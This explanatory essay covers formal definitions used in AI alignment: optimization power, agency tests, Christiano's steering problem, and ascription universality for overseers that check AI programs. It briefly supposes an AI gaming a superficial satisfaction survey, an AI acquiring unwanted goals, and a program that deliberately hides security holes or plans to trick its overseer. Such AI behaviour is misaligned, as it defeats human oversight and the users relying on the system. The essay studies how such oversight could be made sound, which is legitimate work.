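Suppose a robot's goal is to have ten lights on, and it succeeds. If all 1,024 combinations of on and off are equally likely, it gets 10 bits. If the lights are in an office where each one is on 90% of the time anyway, the chance that all ten are on is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and the robot gets only 1.5 bits. In a building where each light is on only 10% of the time, the robot gets 33 bits for doing the same thing.

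In a later post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes the distribution as the probabilities in the absence of optimization, which makes the baseline an imagined world without the optimizer. He also gives a reason why people choose different baselines. Humans give no credit for solutions they find obvious, even ones a chimpanzee or a snail might never find. Measured from that level, a machine that falls short of the obvious solution seems stupid, even if it does far better than chance.

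The measure also needs a preference ordering. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if someone decides afterwards that it was the goal. Yudkowsky answers that a goal should be attributed only if it makes predictions shorter. For example, if a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads doesn't shorten the prediction.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post, restates the proposal with an explicit "default" distribution. One commenter objected that finding this distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default has to include the facts that make a task easy or hard, which the measure was supposed to capture. The objection seems right for comparisons between different surroundings. But people can disagree about how often the lights are on in an office and still agree about which of two robots working there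 did better, because changing the distribution never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

A comment on Yudkowsky's post raises another difficulty. If every known optimizer achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence that no optimizer was involved, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. To tell whether something is pursuing a goal, an observer has to compare how well goal pursuit and chance each predict its behaviour.

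### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines agency by comparing two ways of explaining a thing's behaviour, by its physical workings or by its beliefs and goals, building on a distinction made by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain the shape of its path. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

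The method takes a record of a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ and calculates two probabilities. $M_d(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the outputs averaged over a set of devices, which are rules that map inputs directly to outputs. $M_g(y \mid x)$ is the probability averaged over a set of agents, each of which has a goal and usually takes the best action towards it. If the observer starts out thinking that the two explanations are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

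$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, while an agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds |
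|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | Agent, if goals can change | About 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

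The results mostly match what a person would conclude from watching the triangle, and the method can recognise an agent that pursues its goal clumsily. But the experimenters moved the triangle themselves on a small grid and did not test whether human observers would agree with the results.

The fifth path shows that the odds depend heavily on which explanations are compared. The odds of 700 trillion to 1 come from a model in which agents occasionally change their goals. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the odds favor the device explanation by about a trillion to 1. The agent explanation might also have done better for the wall-following triangle if "avoid walls" had been among the permitted goals.

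The starting probabilities also matter when the evidence is modest. An observer who initially gives the triangle a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an agent would raise that to only about 9% after watching it go straight to the magenta balloon. With the even starting odds that Orseau and colleagues use, the probability would be 99.9%.

More evidence usually makes starting assumptions less important, but this doesn't always hold in the general version of the method. One possible device is a program that imitates agents. If the observer weights devices by program length alone, describing any agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, so the evidence for agency can never grow beyond a certain point. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well, but this can make everything look like an agent, because the method doesn't penalise agents for the computation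 they need to plan. They suggest compensating with a handicap for agents, which the observer would also have to choose.

### Whether agency is always relative to a frame

Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows where the system begins and ends. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. On the account of agency they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that checking each of these conditions requires an arbitrary choice. They conclude that every measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, which consists of these four choices.

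The boundary of a system is a choice, because a person holding a stick can count as a system with or without the stick. The source of action also depends on a choice, since one method for finding agents in a causal diagram gives an answer that depends on which variables the diagram includes. Goals are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A system that always responds to the same situation in the same way is adaptive if any variation in its output counts, but fixed if only a change in its rule does.

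The boundary seems the weakest of the four examples. If a person with a stick can do things the person alone can't, these are two systems with different abilities, and neither system's abilities are relative. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that they don't rely on the boundary alone.

The other examples show that a choice can change the verdict, but the conclusion is stronger than they support. On the source of action, Abel and colleagues claim only that two plausible sets of variables disagree in some cases. All plausible sets may still agree in others. The verdict on a person might be the same in every frame that anyone has a good reason to use, and so might the verdict on a pebble. If every frame is allowed, however, the rock with its odd goal may qualify as an agent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The argument therefore depends on which frames are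 reasonable, which Abel and colleagues leave open. They mention predictive power as a possible rule for choosing, which is close to what Orseau and colleagues do.

Unlike in physics, nobody can yet convert a verdict from one frame to another or say what stays the same in all frames. A passenger and someone on the platform disagree about how fast a suitcase on a train is moving, but each can work out the other's figure, and they agree about whether it hits the floor. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof of their claim.

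*a phylogeny of agents*, a forum post, uses ant colonies and language models to discuss how the same system can look different to different observers. Language models, for example, look like conversational partners to some users and like statistical pattern-matchers to computer scientists. *Agents Without Agency*, which draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology, goes further and treats agency as something people settle through social interaction, so a system's status as an agent can change with the observer.

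Biologists have a similar dispute. *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, which replies to critics other than Abel and colleagues, defends agency as a real property of living organisms. Agency arises from molecules and evolution, but phase transitions such as freezing also arise from molecules, and nobody doubts that they are real. This doesn't refute frame-dependence, because a property can be real and still depend on a frame, as speed does. To refute it, a biologist would have to show that organisms count as agents in every reasonable frame.

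### Whether it is enough to declare the reference

None of these results proves that an absolute definition is impossible. Once someone fixes the reference machine, an agent's universal intelligence doesn't change when other agents improve, which is what Legg and Hutter wanted. When Leike and Hutter call AIXI a "relative theory", they mean relative to a convention, the choice of reference machine. That choice sets the weights, like the share of each driving situation in an average score. Optimization power is relative in the more ordinary sense, since it compares the result with a world without the optimizer. So is the agent–device test, which compares two explanations.

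*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure with two explicit reference points, a goal specified by the user and random chance. The measure is how much better the goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. If a system chooses between two doors and takes the one that serves the goal 90% of the time, the goal improves the prediction by about 0.53 bits per choice. At 50% the improvement is zero. At 10% it is about 0.53 bits again, because a system that reliably avoids the goal is just as predictable. The explicit reference points let readers who object to this result see which part of the definition to change.

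Publishing the reference makes a score reproducible, but the score is still useless if the reference is a machine on which doing nothing counts as highly intelligent. A better check is to vary the reference within reasonable limits and see which conclusions hold. Orseau and colleagues partly did this. When they allowed agents to change their goals, the verdict reversed for the triangle that turned from one balloon to another, but changed little for the other five paths.

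## Defining usefulness by replacing a reference person

*The Steering Problem*, by Christiano, asks whether programmers with access to human-level mental abilities could write a program that is as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. This definition of usefulness is based on the trust people place in someone competent who wants a job to go well. For example, people who hire a conference organiser rarely write down everything that makes a conference good. They trust the organiser to notice problems, such as a lack of vegetarian food.

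The definition refers to a human because nobody knows how to write a description that would serve instead. Christiano considers three ways a capable AI might run the conference without referring to a human. Its programmers could try to specify what makes a conference good, but the requirements are too complex and varied. The AI could imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than they do, and it would probably do worse unless it knew which of their habits mattered. Or it could maximise the participants' satisfaction, but measuring that thoroughly would add a lot to the cost, and if the survey were superficial, the AI would design the conference to score well on it.

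Christiano therefore picks a particular person, Hugh, as the reference. The programmers get abilities equal to Hugh's, and the problem is to turn those abilities into something as useful as Hugh.

### What it means to match Hugh's abilities

Each ability is a black box that the programmers can use without seeing inside it, and it is guaranteed to perform at Hugh's level. The guarantee takes a different form for each of three abilities.

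A question-answering box receives a statement, such as "a third party will win the next US presidential election", and returns a probability that it is true. The box is Hugh-level if it never makes judgments that are predictably worse than Hugh's. A learning box receives labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and predicts the label of the next one. It is Hugh-level if, after any sequence of examples, its guess is on average at least as good as Hugh's.

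The last box acts in an environment to earn as much reward as it can, with later rewards counting for less. It is Hugh-level if, after any sequence of observations, its expected performance from then on is as good as Hugh's would be. So even if its own mistakes have led it into an unfamiliar situation, it must handle that situation as well as he would.

Hugh has a reasonably powerful computer in all three comparisons. Without one, a box could beat him at interpreting a camera's raw data just because he couldn't display the picture.

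"Predictably worse" also requires someone to do the predicting. Christiano doesn't specify a scoring rule, but a common one gives a forecast $p$ a penalty of $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A judge who thinks the statement has probability $q$ expects the penalty to be

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term is the same for every forecaster, so the judge expects the forecast closer to $q$ to do better. Suppose Hugh gives a new drug a 70% chance of approval and the box gives it 30%. A judge who puts the chance at 60% expects a penalty of 0.33 for the box and 0.25 for Hugh, so the box looks predictably worse. A judge who puts it at 40% expects the reverse.

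A judge who knows more is not always better for this purpose. If the box says a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and Hugh says 51%, the box is right. But a judge who knew in advance that the coin would land heads would rate the box's answer worse. A judge who knows very little can't recognize even a terrible answer. The definition seems to need a judge who knows about as much as Hugh and the box together, and such a person will be hard to find once the box knows more than anyone else. Christiano later tried to define when one system knows everything that another does, a property he called ascription universality.

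### Converting every project

Christiano's definition of usefulness starts from the things people could do with Hugh. Let $H$ be a service that gives access to him, either by simulating him or by consulting him remotely. A project can use as many copies of $H$ as it can afford. A program $P$ is at least as useful as Hugh for a goal $X$ if people can efficiently convert every project that uses $H$ to achieve $X$ into one that uses $P$ to achieve $X$, without making it much more expensive. In symbols, with $Q_H$ for a project that uses Hugh and $Q_P$ for one that uses the program,

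$$\forall\, Q_H \;\; \exists\, Q_P : \quad Q_P \text{ achieves } X, \quad \mathrm{cost}(Q_P) \lesssim \mathrm{cost}(Q_H),$$

and people must be able to find $Q_P$ easily once they have $Q_H$. The 2014 text calls such a program "as useful" as Hugh and the abridged version of 2018 calls it "more useful", but the condition is the same.

Under Christiano's definition, anyone who knows how to achieve $X$ with Hugh can also work out how to achieve it with the program. A reader suggested the simpler requirement that some way to achieve $X$ with the program exists. Christiano replied that the existence of a way doesn't necessarily help someone who can't find it. For example, a program that prints a perfect conference plan whenever someone types in a certain 40-digit number would meet the simpler requirement, but it would be worthless if nobody knew the number.

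The order of the quantifiers also matters. If "there is" comes first, a single way of using the program would have to replace every project that uses Hugh, so it would have to suit both a university with plenty of money but no time and a student society with plenty of time but no money. If "for every" comes first, the university and the society can each convert their project in a different way.

If the definition didn't limit resources and side effects, every program would be as useful as Hugh. A department could replace him with a pocket calculator by hiring another organiser, who then uses the calculator to add up the budget. The conference would be just as good, but the new project would need far more human labour, which the definition rules out. It also rules out much more time, much more computation and significant additional side effects. A program might fill every seat with little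 time, labour or computation by sending 50,000 unsolicited emails in the university's name, but those emails are a significant side effect that Hugh wouldn't have caused.

The following invented figures are for a conference of 300 people. The department values its staff's time at €50 an hour.

| | Hugh | Program, light checking | Program, full checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser's fee or running cost | €8,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
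| Staff time | 10 hours, €500 | 10 hours, €500 | 240 hours, €12,000 |
| **Total** | **€8,500** | **€1,500** | **€13,000** |
| Result | Good conference | Good survey scores, dull talks | Good conference |

The program does the organiser's work for an eighth of Hugh's fee, but it is less useful than Hugh. It doesn't achieve the goal with light checking, and full checking makes the project cost 53% more.

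Suppose an improved version needs only 100 hours of checking. The total falls to €6,000, less than the cost of using Hugh, but the staff still work ten times as many hours as before. The program passes if the department adds everything up in euros, but could fail if it limits each resource separately. Christiano lists the resources without saying how to trade one off against another.

The improved program must also replace Hugh in projects that use him differently. In another department, the staff organise the conference themselves and consult Hugh only about delicate matters, such as whether to withdraw a speaker's invitation. Their 100 hours of work cost €5,000, and they pay Hugh €400. If an equally good conference still costs at least €6,000 with the program, this department would pay 11% more than it does with Hugh. Christiano gives no figure for "much more expensive", so 11% might be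 acceptable, but 50% probably wouldn't be. The definition therefore requires something close to dominance, but across projects instead of tasks.

### What the definition assumes

Christiano relaxes this requirement when moving from one goal to usefulness in general. Informally, a program is "as useful" as Hugh if it is as useful for the tasks people care about most. Someone must have a list of those tasks and decide whether a converted project has achieved its goal. The definition still relies on human judgement about what is good, but it requires much less than a full specification would. It is easier to name "a good conference" as a goal, and to recognise one afterwards, than to write down in advance everything that makes it good.

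Hugh also has to be well motivated, and Christiano suggests two ways to handle this. The first is to require the program to match any human Hugh, given boxes at that person's level. A lazy or hostile Hugh is easy to match, because projects that rely on him achieve little. The hardest Hugh to match at a given level of ability is one who wants to help, so a program that matches everyone also matches him, without anyone having to define good motivation. The second is to say that Hugh is motivated, in the ordinary sense of the word, to help the user's project succeed. This replaces one undefined idea with another, but it is probably an improvement, since employers have a lot of practice judging whether people want to help. Christiano still found the comparison with employees helpful in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he said that the metaphor of a bad employee for an AI with the wrong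 aims was "not that bad".

The assumption of clean black boxes is less realistic. Christiano expected AI research to produce complicated sets of related abilities with no simple guarantees. He argued that the problem is already difficult with clean boxes, that there is little reason to expect messy ones to remove it, and that some of the techniques should carry over. This is reasonable for a research problem, but a solution wouldn't by itself show that a real system was safe. A guarantee that a box predicts as well as Hugh doesn't rule out that it has goals of its own. When Christiano introduced the document, he acknowledged that developers might create unwanted goals while building the abilities, and that the steering problem leaves this danger out.

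In a later review, *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano thought the problem looked much easier than he had expected. He had a candidate solution for each kind of box, but the one for question-answering relied on people behaving sensibly in very exotic situations, and he had little idea whether the one for reward-seeking would work. All these solutions define correct behaviour by what people would do or say under suitable conditions. For example, a judgement counts as a mistake if the person would change it after enough thought and explanation. Christiano saw that an AI built this way might "know" that someone was making a mistake and still not care. He also asked whether a system directed by simulations of young children, or by a dog, could create a good world. If not, it is hard to be confident that adults are a good enough reference.

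### Unlimited computation and abilities above Hugh's

Christiano also considers a box that can run any algorithm in a single step. In a sense, it is Hugh-level at every precisely stated task. It could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, and find the timetable with the fewest clashes by trying every possible timetable. But it couldn't run the conference, because somebody would have to write the algorithm and nobody knows how to define a good conference precisely enough. The programmers also couldn't tell it to use the human concept of a good conference, because nobody can say formally what it would mean for a program to have acquired that concept.

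Probably the best argument for treating usefulness as a separate problem from ability is that unlimited computation would not solve it. The one obvious exception is to simulate Hugh, the reference person, but this requires a complete enough description of him, and the result would never be more useful than he is. Predicting Hugh with ordinary computing power could be worse, because small errors might lead to much worse behaviour and predicting a person accurately is itself a superhuman skill. If Alice does whatever she thinks Bob would do, she may do worse than if she had used her own judgement, however clever Bob is.

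The definition is supposed to apply however capable Hugh is, as long as the boxes are equally capable. But once the boxes are better than any human, there is no real Hugh to consult and no existing project to convert. People can't make up for this by checking all the work themselves. *The Steering Problem* describes a scenario in which a million people oversee as many as a trillion human-level machines. If each person worked 2,000 hours a year, each machine would get about seven seconds of attention a year.

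For abilities above the human level, Christiano replaces Hugh with two requirements. The system should work towards its owner's interests, and it should be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system that anyone could build from the same abilities. The second requirement is still relative, but it now compares the system with another AI, which may have a quite different goal. The first is absolute, so someone again has to say what the owner's interests are, which is the difficulty Hugh was meant to avoid. Christiano concedes that the requirement is harder to make precise at this level.

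Researchers now often discuss the second requirement as the "alignment tax", which *The case for a negative alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of making sure an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. A low tax means that an aligned system can compete, but we still need another way to tell whether a system is aligned.

### Reductions and a reference that fell

Christiano's idea of converting projects comes from computer science. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Someone who instead wants 300 users of whom no two are friends can relabel all pairs of friends as non-friends and all pairs of non-friends as friends, then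 run any program that solves the first problem.

Computer scientists call such a conversion a reduction. If problem A reduces to problem B with little extra computation, B is at least as hard as A. A program that solves B is therefore at least as useful as one that solves A, in nearly the same sense that a program can be as useful as Hugh.

The usual reference problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so as to meet a list of conditions, each of the form "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". Tens of thousands of problems reduce to 3-SAT and to one another, so either all of them have efficient solutions or none does. This result is purely relative, so to estimate how long any of the problems takes, researchers had to assume something about the reference. Many used the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, that there is a constant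 $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. If $c$ were 0.1, every 100 extra variables would multiply the time by about a thousand.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports a result found by an internal Claude model. Fortnow described OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that matters much less, the new algorithm takes time

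$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for any positive $c$ the algorithm eventually needs less time than $2^{cn}$.

The reductions are still valid. A proof that a fast program for problem B would give a fast program for 3-SAT holds whether or not 3-SAT is hard. But researchers have lost any evidence for B's hardness that depended on the hypothesis. Fortnow points out that the hypothesis's consequences may still be true. Similarly, if Hugh turned out to be a poor organiser, a program shown to be as useful as Hugh would still be as useful as him, but this would no longer be a reason to use it.

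The conclusion also no longer holds for some problems that reduce efficiently to 3-SAT, because they benefit from the new algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of Independent Set, the problem of finding a group in which no two people are friends. Some other problems require the solution to form a connected network. The natural way to express this condition in 3-SAT takes about $n \log n$ variables, and the extra variables cancel out the gain. Fortnow says the same about the travelling salesman problem, for which the best algorithm still takes roughly $2^n$ time. As with the calculator and the conference, a conversion exists but is too inefficient to be useful.

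The refutation also makes no practical difference so far to someone with a 3-SAT problem to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The hypothesis was about what happens as problems grow without limit.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can solve satisfiability problems of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't refute it, because their exponent is smaller than $n$ only by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of $n$.

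We can reuse old reductions with the new assumption if we track the size of the problems they produce. If a reduction turns a formula of size $s$ into a problem of size about $s^b$, the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out solving problems of size $N$ in time $2^{N^{1/b-\varepsilon}}$. In the table below, $2^{o(n)}$ means any time whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$.

| Problem | Size after conversion | Time ruled out by the old hypothesis | Time ruled out by the 1990 hypothesis |
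|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Set | about $s$ | $2^{o(n)}$ | $2^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |
| Round trip through every point of a flat network | about $s^2$ | $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$ | $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ |
| One person from each row of a $k \times k$ grid, all of them friends | about $s/\log s$ | $2^{o(k \log k)}$ | $2^{O(k^{1-\varepsilon})}$ |

The first two rows lose little, but the third loses a distinction that matters to specialists. The obvious method for the grid problem takes about $2^{k \log k}$ steps. The old hypothesis ruled out improving this to $2^{k}$, but the older and weaker one doesn't.

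Other researchers recover such distinctions by choosing a different reference. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Szeider proposes assuming that the grid problem is as hard as it seems and deriving other bounds from that. Molter starts from a standard assumption about finding groups of $k$ mutual friends, and recovers many of the old bounds in a slightly weaker form, some from published reductions and others from new ones. Brunner and colleagues have also listed weaker assumptions to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis also fails.

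## Defining when one system knows more than another

An overseer that checks an AI program's work needs to know about anything that could be wrong with it. Suppose the program writes software for a hospital. Someone could give the overseer a list of known kinds of security holes, but the software might contain a kind that isn't listed. Nobody can write a complete list, because it would have to cover every subject the program might work on.

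Comparing the overseer's knowledge with the program's avoids the need to list what the overseer must know. If the overseer knows everything the program knows, the program can't deliberately leave a hole the overseer doesn't know about. The question-answering box in the steering problem only had to match Hugh, but this overseer has to match the program it checks, however capable that program becomes. The hard part is defining what it means for one system to know everything another knows.

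### Blackwell's ordering of information sources

Statisticians have compared sources of information in a precise way since the middle of the last century. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, developed a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. A source is any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world, such as a medical test. One source is more informative than another if it serves every decision problem at least as well. In the notation of Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, source $\mu$ is at least as informative as $\mu'$ if

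$$V(\mu, D) \ge V(\mu', D) \quad \text{for every decision problem } D,$$

where $V(\mu, D)$ is the expected payoff of someone who sees the result from $\mu$ and then makes the best choice in $D$. This is dominance, with decisions in place of tasks.

Often neither source is better. Suppose half of all files contain a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. Scanner A flags half of the files with a backdoor and no clean files. Scanner B flags every file with a backdoor, but also half of the clean ones. Each scanner is wrong about 25 files in 100.

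A bank and a games studio use the scanners to decide which files to release. For the bank, releasing a file with a backdoor is a loss of 10 and rejecting a clean file is a loss of 1. For the studio, these losses are reversed.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | 100% | 67% |
| Chance of a backdoor after no alarm | 33% | 0% |
| Bank's cost per 100 files | 50 | 25 |
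| Studio's cost per 100 files | 25 | 50 |

Scanner A is worthless to the bank because a file that raises no alarm still has a one-in-three chance of containing a backdoor. That risk is too high for the bank, so it rejects every file, as it would without a scanner. Scanner B is worthless to the studio because the studio would accept every file, even one that raised an alarm.

Blackwell proved that, when there are two possible states, one source is at least as informative as another exactly when adding noise to the first can produce the second. For example, ignoring half of scanner A's alarms at random produces a scanner that catches a quarter of the backdoors, so A is more informative than that scanner. Adding noise cannot turn A into B or B into A. Two years later, Blackwell extended the result to more than two states.

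With three states, a tiny change can destroy the ordering, as another of Blackwell's examples shows. Suppose a river is equally likely to be low, normal or high. One gauge has a light that is never on when the river is low, on half the time when it is normal and always on when it is high. A second gauge's light is on 49%, 50% and 52% of the time in those three states. The first gauge is not more informative than the second, even though the second light barely depends on the river's level. Consider a bet that pays €1 if the river is low or high and loses €2 if it is normal. With the first gauge, the expected gain from betting is zero whether the light is on or off. With the second, someone who bets only when the light is on gains a third of a cent on average each time the bet is available.

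*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) relaxes the ordering by letting each source make many independent observations. This ranks more pairs of sources, but it still doesn't rank the two scanners, because A can never prove that a file is clean and B can never prove that it has a backdoor, however many times they check it.

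Blackwell's ordering also covers only what a source reveals, not what someone works out from it. Two engineers who read the same code have the same information, but only one of them may notice the backdoor. An overseer may well have the same data as the program it checks, so the comparison depends on which of them infers more from it.

### Epistemic dominance

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano proposed what he described as a preliminary definition for this case. The overseer's beliefs are its answers to questions, but the program may not answer questions, so people have to ascribe beliefs to it. For example, someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can infer from its moves which positions it "believes" are lost, while someone who assumes that it is imitating a human player will infer beliefs about what people do. Christiano's definition requires the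 overseer to match the beliefs that every reasonable interpretation produces.

One commenter objected that behaviour alone can't determine what a system believes, just as it can't determine what the system wants, so the interpreter is prescribing the beliefs. Christiano replied to a similar question that he doesn't assume there is a fact of the matter. Adding arbitrary beliefs, such as a pocket calculator's views on what pleases God, doesn't make a system harder to match, because only real work makes beliefs accurate. This answers much of the objection but leaves "reasonable" undefined. An interpreter who solved chess and then credited the solution to a trivial program would make the standard impossible to meet. Christiano rules this out only informally, by saying the interpretation must not do the hard work itself.

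The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. Let $\mathbb{E}_1[X]$ be the overseer's estimate of a quantity $X$, and let $\mathbb{E}_2[X]$ be the program's. The definition also needs a judge, whose own expectations are $\mathbb{E}$. From the judge's point of view, the overseer *dominates* the program if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitable piece of information $\Phi$ about the two sets of estimates,

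$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1, \mathbb{E}_2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1, \mathbb{E}_2)\big].$$

The judge expects the overseer's estimate to be right on average, whatever the judge learns about the two systems' estimates. If the overseer's estimate of the chance of a backdoor is about 20% and the program's is about 90%, a judge who learns both must settle on about 20%.

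Suppose the overseer gives the same estimate, 20%, for 200 files.

| Program's estimate | Files | Backdoors if the overseer dominates | Backdoors if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 90% | 100 | 20 | 35 |

In both cases 40 of the 200 files have a backdoor, so 20% is right on average. In the last column, however, the overseer lacks some information that the program has. A judge who learns that the program's estimate is 90% should raise the chance of a backdoor from 20% to 35%. Yet the program's forecasts in this column are worse, with an average squared error of 0.29 compared with 0.16 for the overseer. An overseer can therefore be much more accurate than a program without knowing everything the program knows.

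No overseer could be more accurate on every question, because learning almost any true fact makes some estimates worse. Suppose a die has landed on four. Someone who learns only that the number is even knows more than someone who has learned nothing, but now gives a six a chance of 33% instead of 17%, which is further from the truth. Christiano therefore relies on what a judge expects instead of requiring the overseer to be more accurate on every question.

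Dominance also depends on how a system reaches its answers. Suppose two programs both report that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes. One calculates the figure from the design, while the other prints a guess that somebody typed in. A judge who knows how the programs work, but doesn't know the right answer, will trust only the first. One program can therefore dominate a third system that the other doesn't, even though both programs give the same answers.

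### An overseer that grows with its rival

No fixed overseer can dominate every program, because someone can always write a program more sophisticated than the overseer. Christiano therefore pairs each program $C$ with an overseer $A[C]$ that has more resources when $C$ is more complex. The family of overseers is *ascription universal* if $A[C]$ dominates $C$ for every program $C$, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to $C$.

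In the idealised version, $A[C]$ depends only on how complex $C$ is. In the practical version, the overseer can also use $C$ as a hint, for instance by inspecting the network's internal activity throughout training. Either way, Christiano wants the overseer to be only slightly more powerful than the program. In the comments he mentioned a scheme in which people delegate parts of a question to others, who can delegate in turn. He hoped that, for some constant $k$, such a group with a budget of $kn$ would dominate one with a budget of $n$. If $k$ were 3, overseeing a group with a budget of 1,000 steps would take 3,000 steps.

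The requirement is hard to meet because a program may work well for reasons that nobody understands. Suppose it predicts events in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom. If its predictions have been good, the simulation probably contains accurate information about Alice and Bob, but the overseer has to extract this from a description of atoms. Christiano hoped that finding a way to extract it would not be much harder than finding the simulation, but he had no proof. He worried most about methods that work without anyone understanding why.

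*What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, a forum question, contrasts this definition with another of the same name. The other definition only requires a system's explicit beliefs to contain as much information as any other beliefs that someone could ascribe to it. A streetlight that switches on at dusk would qualify, because the only useful belief to ascribe to it is about whether it is dark, but it would be useless as an overseer. A system that knows almost nothing can easily reveal everything it knows, so the definition of an overseer has to compare its knowledge with that of the system it oversees.

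### Whose point of view

The main hidden assumption is who the judge is. A universal overseer must know everything the judge knows. Christiano notes that, from his own point of view, a debate he arbitrates might be universal, but one Alice arbitrates could not be unless he believed that she knew everything he did.

A commenter pointed out that no overseer could know a random number that the judge had just thought of. The commenter suggested repairing the definition by requiring that, once the judge has the overseer's estimate of $X$, further information about the two systems should not change her mind about $X$. Christiano replied with a counterexample along these lines. The judge keeps her savings in bank B. The overseer and the program both know that bank A will fail and bank B will survive, but neither knows which bank she uses. The overseer therefore estimates a 50% chance that she will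 lose her savings. If she then learns what either system believes about bank B, her estimate falls to zero. The overseer therefore doesn't meet the repaired definition, even though it knows everything the program knows.

Christiano accepts the dependence on a judge because he wants the definition to address the reason people worry about AI. They worry because they expect something bad to happen, and he thinks a method that removes the reason for this expectation has dealt with the original problem. If a program plans to trick the overseer, dominance implies that the judge doesn't expect the trick to work. He admits that the program may still succeed by luck if it acts on an assumption that the overseer thinks is silly but that turns out to be true. If someone searches through many programs for one that gets lucky, the overseer has to dominate the whole search, not just the program it finds.

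This defence depends on what the judge knows, and a judge's ignorance can make the standard easier to meet. A judge who doesn't know that a strange forecasting method has an excellent record sees nothing to learn from it, so an overseer that ignores the method may still dominate from that judge's point of view. Christiano discussed a similar case with a commenter who saw no reason to trust a less informed point of view than one's own. Christiano thought you should be fairly happy overall with an AI system that you would expect to be safe if you lacked your knowledge of chemistry, even though it might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. But he said that needing such arguments was a sign that the definition was deficient.

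He hoped that a better definition would refer to justified belief rather than to any particular judge. Philosophers have long worked on justified belief without producing an account precise enough for this purpose. Until someone does, people have to decide which vantage points are reasonable, much as they do for the frames that agency may depend on.

### Errors that an observer could predict

Yudkowsky defines a simpler notion, *efficiency*. A system is efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it makes no errors that the observer could predict. Its estimates may be wrong, but the observer can't tell in which direction. For example, an ordinary investor can be confident that a share price will change by next month without knowing whether it will rise or fall. The same applies to choices. A beginner who thinks a strong chess program has missed a good move should assume that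 they have missed something themselves.

Efficiency involves two parties, because the observer who judges the system is also the one it is compared with, whereas dominance separates these roles. For example, the overseer gave all 200 files a 20% chance of a backdoor, when the true rates were 5% and 35%. It is efficient relative to a person who has no other information about the files, but not relative to a person who can see the program's estimates.

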